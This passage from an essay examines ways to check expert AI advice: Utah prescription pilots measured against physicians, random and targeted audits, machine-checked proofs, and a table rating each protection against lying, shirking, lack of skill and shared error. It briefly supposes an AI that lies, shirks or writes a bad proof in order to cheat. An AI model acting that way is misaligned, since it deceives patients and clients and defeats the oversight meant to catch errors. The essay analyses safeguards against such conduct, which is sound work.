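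Another Utah pilot has a harder test. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, the AI must agree with physicians in over 98 percent of 250 cases and then in over 99 percent of the next 1,000. If physicians objected to every error and to nothing else, an AI that was wrong 1 percent of the time would have an 89 percent chance of passing the first step and a 46 percent chance of passing the second. An AI that was wrong 3 percent of the time would almost never pass both.

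Physicians' judgments, however, are a less precise check on an AI's accuracy. In the Doctronic pilot, the first physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second physician approved 97 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and counting a case as correct if either of two physicians approves it is generous. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is somewhat reassuring, but when physicians disagree with each other in several cases out of a hundred, their agreement with the AI cannot show whether it is wrong 1 percent of the time or 3.

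Auditing a sample of prescriptions also does little to protect the individual patient. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a 10 percent audit will find about one of them. The other nine patients will already have started using the wrong cream. That is tolerable when the drug treats acne, but a similar error with warfarin would not be.

Auditors can find more errors by choosing which cases to check. Suppose 2 percent of patients have rosacea, a skin condition that resembles acne, and the AI treats half of them wrongly. Its overall error rate is then 1 percent, so auditors would find about one error in a random sample of 100 patients. If they checked 20 patients with signs of rosacea instead, they would find about ten. Someone has to suspect rosacea first, though, and patients' complaints may be the best clue.

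### Advice with a proof attached

In a few fields, the client can fully check an expert's work without understanding it. The expert states exactly what the work achieves and supplies a proof in a formal language. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. For the stated property, the service is no longer a credence good.

Before AI could write them, such proofs took too much work to be practical for ordinary software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work of verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with a company called Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some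 cases it first had to fix bugs it found.

The client has to trust the proof checker but not Claude, because the checker rejects a bad proof whether Claude was careless or wanted to cheat when writing it. If a second model shared all of Claude's misconceptions and wrote the same bad proof, the checker would reject it again.

The client still needs to know whether the AI has proved the properties he needs. Suppose he asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the AI proves that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that specification. The specification also has to require that every name in the input appears in the output.

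For the advice service, the AI might prove that the program never approves a drug combination on its list of dangerous ones. If the list omits the combination of warfarin and fluconazole, the proof is still correct, but the program could approve that combination, which can cause serious bleeding.

Real specifications can be narrow too. One of Anthropic's proofs, for a library used with RISC-V chips, shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error. The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. A user who saw only the word "verified" might expect much more than the proof guarantees.

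Checking that a formal statement says what the client wants is often easier in mathematics than in software. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude's proof of the theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits on one line that many people can read. Software rarely has such a short description. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes that people define what counts as correct once for a whole class of tasks and let machines check each result. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in the definition affects every task in the class.

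Most expert advice cannot have a proof of this kind. For example, nobody can write down, in a form a proof checker could use, what it means for a man with burning chest pain to be having a heart attack.

### What each protection can catch

In this table, a shared error is a mistake that the checker would make too.

| Protection | Lying | Shirking | Lack of skill | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
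| Second model | Good, if the seller does not control it | Good, if it does the work afresh | Partial | None |
| Doctor reviews the AI | Partial, if she sees the evidence | Partial, if she sees what the AI checked | Only where she can tell that it is wrong | None |
| AI checks the doctor | Weak, since she can falsify her notes | Good, if the gap shows in her notes | Good for the errors it recognises | None |
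| AI declines when unsure | None | Weak | Good, if its doubts match its errors | None |
| Fixed limits on what the AI may do | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Good for dangers somebody foresaw |
| Random audit | Good, if the auditor is independent | Good over many cases | Reveals the error rate but misses most individual errors | None |
| Machine-checked proof | Complete for the stated property | Complete for the stated property | Complete for the stated property | Complete, unless the stated property is the wrong one |
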